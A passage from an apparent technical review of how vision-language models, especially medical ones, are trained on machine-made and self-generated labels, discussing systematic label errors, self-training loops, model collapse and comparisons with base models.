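Older methods for noisy labels did much worse in the same experiment. Several of them treat examples with a small loss as correct. One of these is Co-teaching, in which two networks select examples for each other. It ended at 48.0, below the 49.1 of a student with no protection against wrong labels. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports a worse failure on medical images. With 40% of labels wrong and the errors unevenly distributed between classes, Co-teaching reached 68% accuracy overall but recognised no cases in three of the rarer classes.

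### Scattered and systematic errors in medicine

A student model for medicine may start with less relevant knowledge than Gou and colleagues' student, which was built from a language model and an encoder that could already recognise things like sandwiches and giraffes. The generator may also lack medical knowledge. *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* (2026) notes that a generator's knowledge of the field limits the quality of its data, and that GPT-4 failed on 35% of clinicians' instructions about electronic health records.

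The pattern of errors also matters. GPT-4o changed labels chosen at random, so other images of the same kind kept their correct labels. But a generator that can't recognise a small pneumothorax will miss it on nearly every film that shows one.

Student models do seem to inherit such errors. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) tested this on a text task, marking names and terms in a passage. A language model labelled the training passages, a smaller model learned from them, and both then labelled the same test passages. The labelling model had also made an error in 78.9% of the places where the smaller model missed a term, and in 63.4% of the places where the smaller model invented one. Some of this overlap must come from passages that are hard for any model, so these figures are upper limits on the share of errors the student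 inherited.

*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) compares scattered and systematic errors in three kinds of medical image. Its student models are image classifiers, which output a category instead of text, but the experiment varies both the number of expert labels and the kind of error. The machine-made labels come from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches biomedical images with text.

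The clearest results are for PatchCamelyon, a collection of small lymph-node tissue images, half of which contain metastatic breast cancer. BiomedCLIP mislabelled 27.2% of the images. For comparison, the researchers flipped 27.2% of the true labels at random. The scores below are AUC values, the probability that a student ranks an image with cancer above one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

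| Expert labels | No other labels | Plus 1,000 from BiomedCLIP | Plus 50,000 from BiomedCLIP | Plus 50,000 with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.946 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.846 | 0.940 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.958 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.908 | 0.857 | 0.958 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.954 | 0.874 | – |

At the same error rate, a student trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored about 0.1 lower than one trained on randomly flipped labels. Random errors largely cancel out, whereas the student learns to repeat BiomedCLIP's errors. A larger student did not help. With mostly machine-made labels, six classifiers ranging from 8 to 89 million parameters all scored between 0.841 and 0.865, close to BiomedCLIP's 0.84.

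Xu and colleagues describe the student's error R with a formula that separates the two effects:

$$R = \frac{\alpha}{(n_g+\lambda n_w)^{\beta}} + \frac{\delta}{(1+\gamma n_g)^{\rho}} + \varepsilon$$

n_g is the number of expert labels and n_w the number of machine-made ones. The first term is the error from having too little data. Both kinds of label reduce it, and λ is the value of a machine-made label relative to an expert one. The second term comes from the labelling model's systematic errors, and only expert labels reduce it. The last term, ε, is the error that no amount of data can remove. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results.

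With purely random errors the second term disappears, and λ follows from information theory. For a balanced yes/no task with error rate η,

$$\lambda = 1 + \eta\log_2\eta + (1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta)$$

An error rate of 27.2% gives λ = 0.16, so 50,000 labels with that error rate should be worth about 7,800 expert ones. In the experiment they were worth less. With ten expert labels added, they gave a score of 0.946, between the results for 1,000 and 5,000 expert labels alone.

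When the researchers fitted the formula to images of skin lesions, λ came out at 1.46 for one student and 3.84 for another. Taken literally, these values would make a BiomedCLIP label more valuable than an expert's, so the direct comparison in the table is better evidence than the formula.

### Rare findings and uncertain labels

On chest X-rays the result reversed, and BiomedCLIP's labels did better than labels with random errors by about 0.03 to 0.04. The task covered 15 categories, most of them rare. If 5% of X-rays show a finding and random errors flip 40% of the labels, only about 7% of the X-rays labelled positive have the finding, compared with 3% of those labelled negative, so the student has very little to learn from. BiomedCLIP only judged whether an X-ray looked abnormal, and the researchers copied this judgement to all 15 categories. These labels were crude, but abnormal X-rays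 are more likely to show any given disease.

The same copying probably explains the worst result, an AUC of 0.284 for the category "No Finding", because a high abnormality score is evidence against that category. It also weakens the comparison for skin lesions, where the task had eight diagnoses but BiomedCLIP judged only whether a lesion was malignant. Labels with random errors did better than BiomedCLIP's by 0.08 to 0.20, but they were made by flipping labels that covered all eight diagnoses, which BiomedCLIP's never did.

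Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, found a similar weakness to random label errors in a model trained on CT scans. A language model read radiologists' reports and recorded each disease as present, absent or uncertain, and an image encoder learned from these labels. Flipping 40% of the labels at random lowered the encoder's AUC from 0.856 to 0.529, almost to chance. Changing every "uncertain" label to "absent" lowered it only to 0.828, and changing them all to "present" lowered it to 0.785.

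In that study, an encoder trained on machine-made labels reached an AUC of 87.4%, slightly above the 85.8% of one trained on curated labels. When a radiologist checked 565 of the machine-made labels against the reports, only three recorded a disease that was not there. The language model's most common error was to mark a finding as uncertain when the radiologist considered it present. These errors did little harm because training skipped uncertain labels. But the language model only had to sort what radiologists had already written about the scans.

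A model can also have a good AUC and still miss cases. *Disease-Centric Vision-Language Pretraining with Hybrid Visual Encoding for 3D Computed Tomography* (2026) compared the ten diseases with the most accurate machine-made labels and the ten with the least accurate. The AUC was similar for both groups, but sensitivity, the share of actual cases that the model detects, was lower for the group with less accurate labels. Ranking scans correctly, which is what AUC measures, is not enough for a model that writes reports, because it has to state whether a disease is present.

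### When expert labels make machine-made ones harmful

In the PatchCamelyon table, adding machine-made labels to ten expert labels raised the score by up to 0.267. With 100 or more expert labels, every addition lowered the score, and larger additions lowered it more. Xu and colleagues found that the effect switched from raising the score to lowering it at 20 to 50 expert labels for skin lesions and 250 to 500 for chest X-rays.

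The turning point varied widely between findings on the same X-rays. Machine-made labels never helped with "No Finding", but they still helped with pneumonia alongside 5,000 expert labels. A developer who looks only at the average could discard labels that help with one finding or keep labels that worsen results for another.

The researchers derived a rule that machine-made labels should be added only if a student trained on the expert labels alone does worse than the labelling model on the same validation images. The rule correctly predicted whether adding the labels would help or hurt in 39 of 42 settings, and 10 to 50 validation images can be enough to apply it.

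These turning points are very low and may not hold for VLMs that write text. A classifier chooses between a few categories, which it can learn from a few examples, and BiomedCLIP is a weak labelling model by 2026 standards. The experiment also mixed all labels in one training run with equal weight, so 50,000 machine-made labels outweighed 100 from experts. Gou and colleagues' results suggest that training on the expert labels last would keep more of their benefit.

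### Marking invented details in video captions

*Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (Nakada, Saito and colleagues, 2025) compared equal numbers of human and machine-made labels for training a student model that writes text. The student receives a video and a caption and has to mark the words that the video does not support. If the video shows a woman playing the drums and the caption describes "a man playing the drums in the school", the student should mark "man" and "in the school".

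People marked such errors in captions that two video models wrote. For the machine-made version, VideoLLaMA3 captioned 500,000 videos, and the researchers kept the 10,000 captions that best matched their videos. A language model then inserted errors, so the position of each was known. The score, F0.5, combines the share of words marked by the student that are wrong with the share of wrong words that the student finds, and gives more weight to the first.

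| Training examples | F0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| 500 machine-made | 42.5% |
| 500 human | 55.6% |
| About 5,000 machine-made | 55.8% |
| 10,000 machine-made | 57.2% |

One human example was therefore about as useful as ten machine-made ones, and a large enough set of machine-made examples worked equally well. The ratio probably exaggerates the difference in label quality. The human examples came from the same collection as the test, with captions by the same two video models, so the students trained on them had already seen the kind of error in the test, while the inserted errors were artificial.

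Any mistakes already in VideoLLaMA3's original captions also went unmarked in the machine-made examples, so the student learned to leave such mistakes alone. This may partly explain why the student trained on 10,000 examples found only 34.3% of the wrong words, although 68.6% of the words it marked were indeed wrong.

### Endoscopy reports corrected by experts

Correcting a machine-made description takes less expert time than writing one from scratch. *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models*, by Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues, used this approach for 1,816 endoscopy images from the Kvasir collection. GPT-4o described each image, covering 12 diagnostic questions on topics such as polyps, bleeding and instruments. Four experts then marked and corrected every sentence that contained an error.

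Only 30.4% of the descriptions were entirely correct, and 1.7% had an error in every sentence. The share of entirely correct descriptions is lower than GPT-4o's 86.0% accuracy on the individual questions because an entirely correct description needs all 12 answers to be right. If the errors fell at random, 86% accuracy per question would leave only about 16% of the descriptions without a mistake.

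The researchers trained four open models either to write the corrected description directly or to identify the faulty sentences in GPT-4o's description and then correct them. The table shows the share of the diagnostic questions that each model's description answered correctly.

| Model | Before training | Trained to write the description | Trained to correct GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.9% | 83.1% | 90.9% |
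| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 65.2% | 83.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.6% | 83.3% | 90.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 55.3% | 82.9% | 88.4% |

Training on corrected descriptions of only 1,450 images raised every model's accuracy by 16 to 32 points. But no model was trained on the uncorrected descriptions, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the experts' corrections. Even after training, the models scored slightly below GPT-4o's uncorrected text. This comparison somewhat favours GPT-4o, because the reference answers are edited versions of what it wrote.

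Khanal and colleagues attribute the higher scores in the last column to learning from mistakes, but a simpler explanation is that these models had a draft to work from. Their wording matched the reference descriptions almost exactly as closely as GPT-4o's did, and far more closely than that of the models trained to write directly. This suggests that they received GPT-4o's text in the test and edited it. They scored 2 to 5 points higher than that draft. An expert rated 30 of LLaVA's answers per version from 1 to 5 and saw little difference between the two training methods, which averaged 3.24 and 3.36.

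### A small amount of machine-made text

Human labels and machine-made ones can also serve different purposes. *Vision-Flan* combined 1.66 million human-labelled examples from 187 tasks with the LLaVA data written by GPT-4. The human labels were mostly a word or a short phrase. A student model trained on them alone did well on tests of skill but gave curt answers, and scored only 38.5 on LLaVA-Bench, which measures how well answers match human preferences.

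Further training on 1,000 of GPT-4's examples raised the student's preference score to 78.3, while its MME result fell slightly, from 1,538 to 1,491. Using more than 1,000 examples lowered the preference score again and made the student more likely to answer "yes" when asked about objects that were not in the image.

The order of training mattered too, as this comparison shows.

| Training | GPT-4 examples | MME | LLaVA-Bench |
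|---|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT-4 data mixed | 1,000 | 1,364 | 52.7 |
| Human and GPT-4 data mixed | 158,000 | 1,318 | 63.9 |
| Human data first, then GPT-4 data | 1,000 | 1,491 | 78.3 |

When 1,000 long answers are mixed with more than a million short ones, they have almost no influence. In a separate stage at the end of training, they can change the student's style without much effect on its skill. For medical data, Cheng and colleagues instead found that a single stage worked better than two, but the first of their two stages consisted only of captions, and both relied on machine-made text.

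The variety of the human tasks may have mattered as much as the fact that people wrote the labels. The student scored 724 on MME when trained on 100,000 examples from ten tasks, and 1,314 when the same number of examples was spread over all 187 tasks. Developers in a specialised field rarely have that many kinds of human label, although existing records of diagnoses, outlines and measurements could provide some. The experiment suggests that they need GPT-4's long answers mainly for style, and that a small, carefully checked set of those answers could be enough.

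### Images made to fit their labels

Another way to avoid wrong labels is to write the label first and generate an image to match. *VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten basic visual skills, such as judging depth or the direction an object faces. GPT-5.2 wrote a question, its answer and a detailed description of an image in which the answer would be true. A Google image generator made the image, and Gemini 3 Pro checked whether it matched.

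The labels are correct only if the image generator followed the description, and it often did not. The researchers checked 140 pictures by hand and found that 31 (22%) contradicted their labels. Gemini rejected 30 of these and accepted one, a sailboat whose bow pointed right instead of left. It also rejected 10 correct pictures. Of the 100 pictures that remained, 99 were correct.

To test the effect of this check, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on either 1,000 checked or 1,000 unchecked examples about orientation and direction. The model trained on checked examples scored higher on all five reported benchmarks, by 0.3 to 2.6 points. After training on unchecked examples, the model scored lower than it had originally on three of the five. The test is small, but it uses a generator's real errors instead of deliberately falsified answers.

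Training on the full set of 10,000 examples raised the same model's score on a test of three-dimensional perception from 66.0% to 76.5%, while most of its general skills changed little. Training on an equal mix of these examples and LLaVA data also gave better results on visual tests than training on the same amount of LLaVA data alone. The LLaVA data, which Zhou and colleagues call "natural", pairs real photographs with labels written by GPT-4, so this comparison is between two kinds of machine-made label and does not measure the value of human labels.

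In a more controlled test, the researchers captioned real photographs, wrote questions and answers from the captions, and then generated new pictures from the same captions. Students trained on the generated pictures scored higher than those trained on the photographs with the same questions and answers, by 2.6 points on the three-dimensional test and by 0.3 to 2.1 points on four others. This may be because a generated picture is more likely to contain what the caption describes, so a detail that was wrong for the photograph can be true of the new picture.

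In radiology or pathology, this approach would require an image generator that can depict diseases accurately. A generator that had learned the wrong appearance for a small pneumothorax would draw it wrongly every time, and a checking model that had learned the same error would accept the result. Finding that error in a scan would take a specialist, whereas anyone can see which way a sailboat points.

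## Models trained on labels they produced themselves

A model can also write the labels for its own training. This requires no experts, captions or commercial generator, but the model then trains on its own mistakes. Whether it improves depends on what goes into the labels besides its first answer.

### The self-training loop

Self-training repeats four steps:

1. **Label.** The model answers questions about unlabelled images, often several times each. It may also write the questions.
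2. **Select.** A rule keeps some of the answers, for example those on which several attempts agree.
3. **Train.** The developer trains the model on the answers that remain.
4. **Repeat.** The new model labels the same images again, or new ones.

Without the selection step, the loop would achieve almost nothing. Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies of the labels, and if the model draws the labels from its own probabilities, the two already match. A consistency filter changes this. If it keeps a label only when n separate answers agree, and the student then fits the remaining labels exactly, the probability of answer i becomes

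$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{\,n}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,n}}$$

The most probable answer becomes more probable, whether or not it is correct. In the earlier example of scans without a scale bar, the student gave "3 cm" a probability of 45%, and 45% of the lesions measured 3 cm. With a filter that requires three matching answers, this probability rises to 68% after one round and 97% after two. The student is still wrong about 55% of the lesions, but its probabilities are now overconfident, as its wording already was.

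Agreement does remove random errors. Suppose a model is asked whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays shows a pneumothorax, and none does. On 200 films, a skin fold forms a line that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung, and the model answers "yes" 90% of the time. On the other 800, it answers "yes" at random 20% of the time.

| Rule for choosing the label | Labels kept | Wrong, ordinary films | Wrong, films with a skin fold | Share of labels that are wrong |
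|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1,000 | 160 | 180 | 34% |
| Majority of five answers | 1,000 | 46 | 198 | 24% |
| All five answers agree | 380 | 0 | 118 | 31% |

Requiring all five answers to agree eliminates the random errors, but 31% of the remaining labels are wrong, and all of these concern skin folds. If the model learns these labels perfectly, its accuracy on the 1,000 films rises from 66% to 80%, while its accuracy on films with a skin fold falls from 10% to zero. A developer who checks only the average would see an improvement. In the next round the model's five answers always agree, so the filter removes nothing. Anderson and colleagues suspected a similar weakness when combining several prompts failed to reduce invented names in satellite captions.

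### Reconstructing the question from the answer

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency*, check agreement in two directions. They first retrained LLaVA-1.5 on its original 665,000 instruction examples, hiding the question, the answer or both, so that it learned to fill in the missing part. The model then wrote question-and-answer pairs for a million unlabelled web images. For each pair, it answered the question again and also tried to reconstruct the question from the answer. The pair's score is

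$$S = \sqrt{\text{Sim}(Q,Q')\times\text{Sim}(A,A')}$$

where Q and A are the original question and answer, Q′ and A′ are the new versions, and Sim measures how similar two texts are. One rejected answer placed a scene indoors in a white room, but on the second attempt the model placed it outdoors. The researchers kept the 20% of pairs with the highest scores and trained the model on these together with the original 665,000 examples.

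The gains were small. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 79.6% on VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs, and from 62.0% to 63.4% on GQA. On MM-Vet, which tests combinations of skills, the score rose from 30.5 to 33.1. Training on the lowest-scoring 20% of pairs instead left the MM-Vet score almost unchanged at 30.4, so selection mattered there, but it still raised GQA accuracy to 62.9%, more than half of the full gain.

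It is less clear how many false labels the filter removes. GPT-4o judged 85.3% of the kept pairs and 59.9% of the rejected ones to be accurate. Human volunteers judged 89.0% of the kept pairs and 83.0% of the rejected ones to be accurate, but they checked so few pairs that this difference could be due to chance.

In this method, the reverse task of reconstructing the question from the answer adds information beyond the first answer, and the original instruction data help keep the model from drifting. The method can still miss a misreading that the model repeats in both tasks. A model that mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax will probably do so again, and it can easily reconstruct a question about the line on the film from the answer "a pneumothorax".

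In one published example, the models were asked how a film ends. The original model replied that the picture did not provide the ending, although it then speculated. The retrained model recognised *Titanic* and told the story. Deng and colleagues present this as better world knowledge, which is reasonable for a famous film. But if a model became equally willing to go beyond what a scan shows, it would give unsupported detail where it had previously abstained.

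### Checking long descriptions with short questions

VLMs often contradict themselves. LLaVA-1.5 may mention a potted plant in a long description and then answer "No" when asked whether the image contains one. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses these contradictions as a training signal. The model writes three descriptions of an image, and a template turns every object mentioned into a yes/no question for the same model. The description with fewer "no" answers is preferred, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes it more probable relative to the rejected one.

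The method relies on the short answers being more accurate than the descriptions. The researchers checked 100 of the answers by hand for each of two models. LLaVA-1.5's "no" answers were correct for 94% of objects, 80% of attributes and 77% of relations.

After training, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3% on the AMBER benchmark. (One passage of the paper gives the starting value as 29.4%.) The descriptions covered 50.2% of the reference objects, compared with 51.4% before, so the model had not simply become vaguer. But the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate fell only from 26.6% to 25.2%.

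On questions about relations between objects, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 64.5%. The precision and recall figures suggest it had learned to answer "no" too often. It answered "no" to 86.8% of the false relations, up from 60.2%, but only 54.5% of its "no" answers were correct, down from 72.0%.

The extra information here comes from a narrower question about the same image. Han and colleagues describe the method as free of external supervision, but for attributes and relations they used GPT-4 to extract the statements to check. GPT-4 did not judge whether the statements were true.

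### Checking captions with other models

*Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2026) uses much more outside information, in the form of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The model writes a caption, its reasoning and a conclusion. Earlier methods would keep any response with the correct conclusion, so they could keep an explanation that mentions purple particles where there are none.

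Sharma and colleagues also check the caption. A separate model, FG-CLIP, scores how well the caption matches the image, and a text-recognition program compares it with any words printed in the image. If the caption passes but the conclusion is wrong, the model that wrote the caption tries again with it included in the question.

The effect was large for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about language, where most of the images consist of text.

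| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers | 46.5% |
| Self-training, checking only the conclusion | 49.8% |
| Self-training, checking conclusion and caption | 60.7% |
| The same, plus the second attempts | 64.9% |

The full method reached 61.1% with only the text-recognition check and 56.9% with only FG-CLIP. A program that reads text reliably evidently provided much of what the model was missing on these images. Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model, gained less from the method. Its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 78.7%, but ordinary fine-tuning had already raised it to 76.8%.

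The same experiments produced a self-reinforcing error. LLaVA tends to choose option A, which in some subjects is also the most common correct answer. The answer check could not distinguish a reasoned answer from a lucky guess, so the model could pass by choosing A regardless of its reasoning. Each round of training strengthened this habit, which could eventually make the training loop collapse. The researchers therefore had to balance the answer letters in the training data.

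### A teacher with additional notes

The methods above train the model directly on text it wrote. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, October 2026) uses the model's own text only as a hint. The method needs a collection of unlabelled images and a few topics, such as counting or spatial relations.

The model writes a question and an answer about an image. It answers the question again on several versions of the image with altered colours, size or cropping, to test whether the answer stays the same. It also writes notes, which can be a detailed caption, a list of objects with their positions, or both. A program uses the positions to work out relations between objects, such as "left of".

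Two copies of the model then process the same question. The student receives the image x and the question q, while the teacher also receives the notes. For each token of the student's own answer, training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's:

$$P_\theta(\cdot\mid x,q,w_{<t}) \;\longrightarrow\; P_\phi(\cdot\mid x,q,z,w_{<t})$$

Here w₍<t₎ stands for the tokens written so far, θ for the student's parameters and φ for the teacher's. The teacher is a running average of recent versions of the student, so a single bad batch of data has little influence on it. In a test on text, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 47.7% with this averaging and only to 38.1% without it.

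The researchers tested the visual version on two small Google models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B.

| Model | Teacher's notes | VQAv2 | POPE F1 | POPE accuracy | POPE recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Before training | 49.1 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 72.9 |
| E2B | Caption | 54.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 74.0 |
| E2B | Object positions | 55.7 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 77.4 |
| E2B | Both | 56.0 | 84.6 | 85.0 | 77.4 |
| E4B | Before training | 55.9 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 78.0 |
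| E4B | Caption | 58.0 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 86.4 |
| E4B | Object positions | 59.6 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 86.4 |
| E4B | Both | 59.2 | 87.0 | 86.6 | 84.2 |

E2B gained 6.9 points on VQAv2, which is substantial for a method without human labels. Object positions helped more than captions, probably because locating objects is a separate skill and a program can derive reliable relations from the positions.

The improvement in the POPE scores is in recall, the share of objects present in the image that a model confirms. The scores do not show that the models hallucinated less. With both kinds of notes, the rate at which the models correctly rejected absent objects, inferred from accuracy and recall, fell by about one point for E2B and three for E4B.

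In text-only tests, using the text as a hint limits the damage from wrong answers. Sick and colleagues switched off their filters and replaced 75% of the generated answers with wrong ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers gave an accuracy of 33.1%, below the untrained model's 37.5%, while their method reached 40.8%. The teacher follows a wrong hint only as far as it already rates the answer as plausible, and inserted errors are often implausible. This protection should be weakest against the model's own habitual errors, which it does rate as plausible and which matter most in self-training. The researchers acknowledge that consistent errors still enter the training data.

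### Self-training with captions or a stronger model

AdaMLLM is partly a case of self-training, because one of its students, LLaVA-v1.6, was also the synthesiser's base model. But the synthesiser also had captions, which could include findings the model would not have recognised. The 13.6-point gain in biomedicine is therefore weak evidence of what a model can learn from unlabelled images alone.

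In *Self-Training Large Language and Vision Assistant for Medical Question-Answering*, Sun, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained STLLaVA-Med to generate its own medical instruction data. As with AdaMLLM, the model had outside help. The additional information came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, which oversaw the subsequent preference training. The researchers report competitive results on three medical question sets with only 9% of the medical data.

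### What happens over repeated rounds

Most gains come in the early rounds. A second round with new images raised the MM-Vet score of Deng and colleagues' model from 33.1 to 33.9 and left its GQA score about the same. In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel of Peers* (2025), several models give one another feedback, and the gains level off after the third round. In Sick and colleagues' text experiments, accuracy was 43.1% after three rounds, 47.7% after seven, and 46.2% after 12 and 20.

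Training a model repeatedly on its own answers can narrow what it learns, even if every selected answer is correct. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-7B for five rounds on mathematical problems with images. The model attempted each problem several times, and the researchers kept only the attempts with the correct answer. If the model solves an easy problem in seven of eight attempts and a hard one in one of eight, the easy problem contributes seven training examples and the hard problem contributes one.

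The easiest of five difficulty levels made up 51.1% of the selected data, and the hardest was almost absent. This imbalance grew with each round, and answers to the hardest problems shrank by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens. Making 16 attempts per problem instead of four led to a score 3.89 points higher after the first round but 0.39 points lower after the fifth. In the experiment with eight attempts, the model's average score still rose from 31.2 to 41.0. Giving hard problems more weight raised the final average to between 41.8 and 42.8.

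Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, found a similar pattern in text models. After training on accumulated machine-made data, Llama-3-8B got better at some kinds of arithmetic problem it already handled well, such as those about money, and worse in areas where it was weak, such as algebra. Overall accuracy can hide this, as in the skin-fold example.

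Their remedy generates new questions about the model's weaknesses and keeps those on which the model's answers vary moderately. A question is either too easy or one the model gets wrong with confidence if the answers hardly vary, and probably too hard if they vary a great deal. With this method, Llama-3.2-3B improved steadily over nine rounds. After five, its average on four tests had risen from 46.3% to 48.4%. Training on the original human data alone gave 47.5%, and a simpler way of generating questions gave 46.7%.

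This result does not show that a closed loop is safe. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini verified the answers, the human data stayed in the training set, and every round restarted from the base model. Luo and colleagues note that these conditions limit how far accuracy can fall.

With fewer safeguards, models can deteriorate badly, a problem called model collapse. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, studied it in BLIP-2, the captioning model used on satellite images for RS5M. BLIP-2 captioned 1,000 everyday photographs, trained on its captions and repeated this ten times. Measured by CLIP, the captions matched the photographs better until the third generation, then slowly became worse. Their vocabulary grew while their grammar deteriorated, whereas collapse in text models usually makes the output more repetitive.

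The table compares the tenth generation under different conditions. BLEU-4 measures how many four-word sequences a caption shares with human captions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the training captions or images | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| New captions from the latest BLIP-2 each time | 0.017 |
| Captions from the original BLIP-2 only | 0.039 |
| BLIP-2's captions mixed with those of another, unchanging model | 0.071 |
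| New images for BLIP-2's captions, from an unchanging image generator | 0.032 |
| The same, but the image generator also trains on the generated data | 0.009 |

A model that stays fixed seems to slow the decline, while two models that learn from each other's output may speed it up. The evidence is limited because all the scores are very low and some of the differences are within the margin of error. BLIP-2's captions were also longer than the human ones from the start, which lowers BLEU-4 regardless of quality. The study did not count hallucinations, and better agreement with CLIP does not rule them out.

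### When the first answers are often wrong

Self-training on everyday photographs can work because the models already have much of the knowledge they need. Veikherman and colleagues found that VLMs often hold evidence of the right answer even when they give a wrong one, at least if the object is clearly visible. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only amplify existing knowledge. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026) improved its models by 1.9 to 3.6 points on several image-understanding tests using only unlabelled images, but it reports a similar limit, since the quality of the model's own answers bounds the quality of its training. If the encoder's output contains no information about a small pneumothorax, repeated questions cannot recover it.

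Self-checking can work poorly in pathology, where the median open model in CaseScope correctly judged 62.0% of statements about tissue. Suppose a developer followed Han and colleagues in having a model check its own descriptions, the model had this same accuracy on true and false statements, and 20% of the statements were false. Only 29% of the statements it rejected would be false, compared with 83% if its accuracy were 95%. The weaker check would also reject 38% of the true statements, and each rejection would count against the description, so training would reward short descriptions as well as accurate ones.

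A model might still learn more from unfamiliar kinds of images. Deng and colleagues found that gains shrink when the unlabelled images closely resemble those a model has already trained on. Medical and satellite images are less familiar, but this also makes the model's first answers about them less reliable. Results on everyday photographs cannot show which effect is stronger.

Few studies seem to have tested self-training directly on specialised images. *Med-Evo* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to unlabelled medical test questions and reports an accuracy improvement of 10.43% on SLAKE with Qwen2.5-VL. The result is encouraging but may not carry over to new patients, because the model was trained on the test data. *MedFact-R1* (2025) retrieves outside medical knowledge to create its labels and uses GPT-4 to judge whether the reasoning fits the answer. The retrieved knowledge can correct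 a false statement about a disease but cannot establish whether a particular scan shows that disease.

The closest examples in remote sensing produce category labels rather than text. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), a survey, describes RS-CLIP, which trains first on the images it labels most confidently and gradually adds others. This reduces noise in the early rounds, but systematic errors that the model makes with high confidence would also enter the training data first. *Vision-Language Model Purified Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation for Remote Sensing Images* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to assign a category to every pixel of a satellite image. A separate VLM corrects uncertain labels when it disagrees with them, which can help with errors that the two models do not share.

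## Comparisons of released medical models with the models they were built from

Anyone can download a medical VLM and the general model it was built from, and give both the same questions. This tests the finished product that a hospital might use, and shows whether the developers' changes produced a better model overall. For LLaVA-Med, the best-known example, they mostly did not. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of wrong labels, because the developers changed the training data, the style of the answers and sometimes the image encoder together.

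### A separate prompt for each model

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared two medical VLMs with their exact base models. LLaVA-Med was built from the first version of LLaVA and trained on the data that GPT-4 wrote without seeing the images. Med-Flamingo was built from OpenFlamingo and trained on medical textbooks and research articles. The comparison used eight sets of questions with fixed answers: three from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, and five from medical subjects in MMMU, a collection of academic exam questions with images.

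A model's answer can depend on how the prompt is laid out, and the best layout for one model is rarely the best for another. Jeong and colleagues therefore tried 11 layouts for each model on separate validation questions and kept the best one. They repeated the test with three solved examples in the prompt, choosing from 110 combinations of layout and examples. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a difference as statistically significant only if its 95% interval excluded zero.

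The table gives the number of test sets on which each medical model did better than its base, worse, or neither.

| Medical model | Examples in the prompt | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | None | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Three | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Med-Flamingo-9B | None | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Med-Flamingo-9B | Three | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Machine-made labels cannot be the only reason for this, because people wrote the textbooks and articles that Med-Flamingo learned from. The seven medical text models in the study did no better. With three examples in the prompt, they beat their base models in 12.1% of comparisons and lost in 38.2%.

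The many ties are weaker evidence than they look. Ten of the 16 comparisons without examples used MMMU subjects with only 25 test questions each, so they had little chance of detecting a modest improvement. If exactly one model were right on ten of the 25 questions, for example, the same model would have to be right on about eight of those ten for the difference to be significant.

Some of the losses came from the form of the answers. In another run, the models could output only the letter of an option. Without examples, the two medical VLMs then did worse than their base models in one comparison instead of three, but still did better in only one.

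The study also shows how a developer could reach the opposite conclusion. When the researchers chose the layout for the medical model alone, gave the base model the same prompt and ignored statistical uncertainty, the medical VLMs won ten of the 16 comparisons instead of one.

A base model that at first answers as well as its medical version might still be a worse starting point for further training. In an extended study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) trained both models of each pair on the training questions that accompany the test sets. The medical VLMs again showed little or no improvement over their base models. Medical text models gained an average of 1.6% in accuracy on exam-style questions.

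Both studies used only questions with fixed answers, so they did not measure what the models invent in longer descriptions. The VLMs also date from 2023, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that newer medical models may do better.

### Four diagnostic tasks

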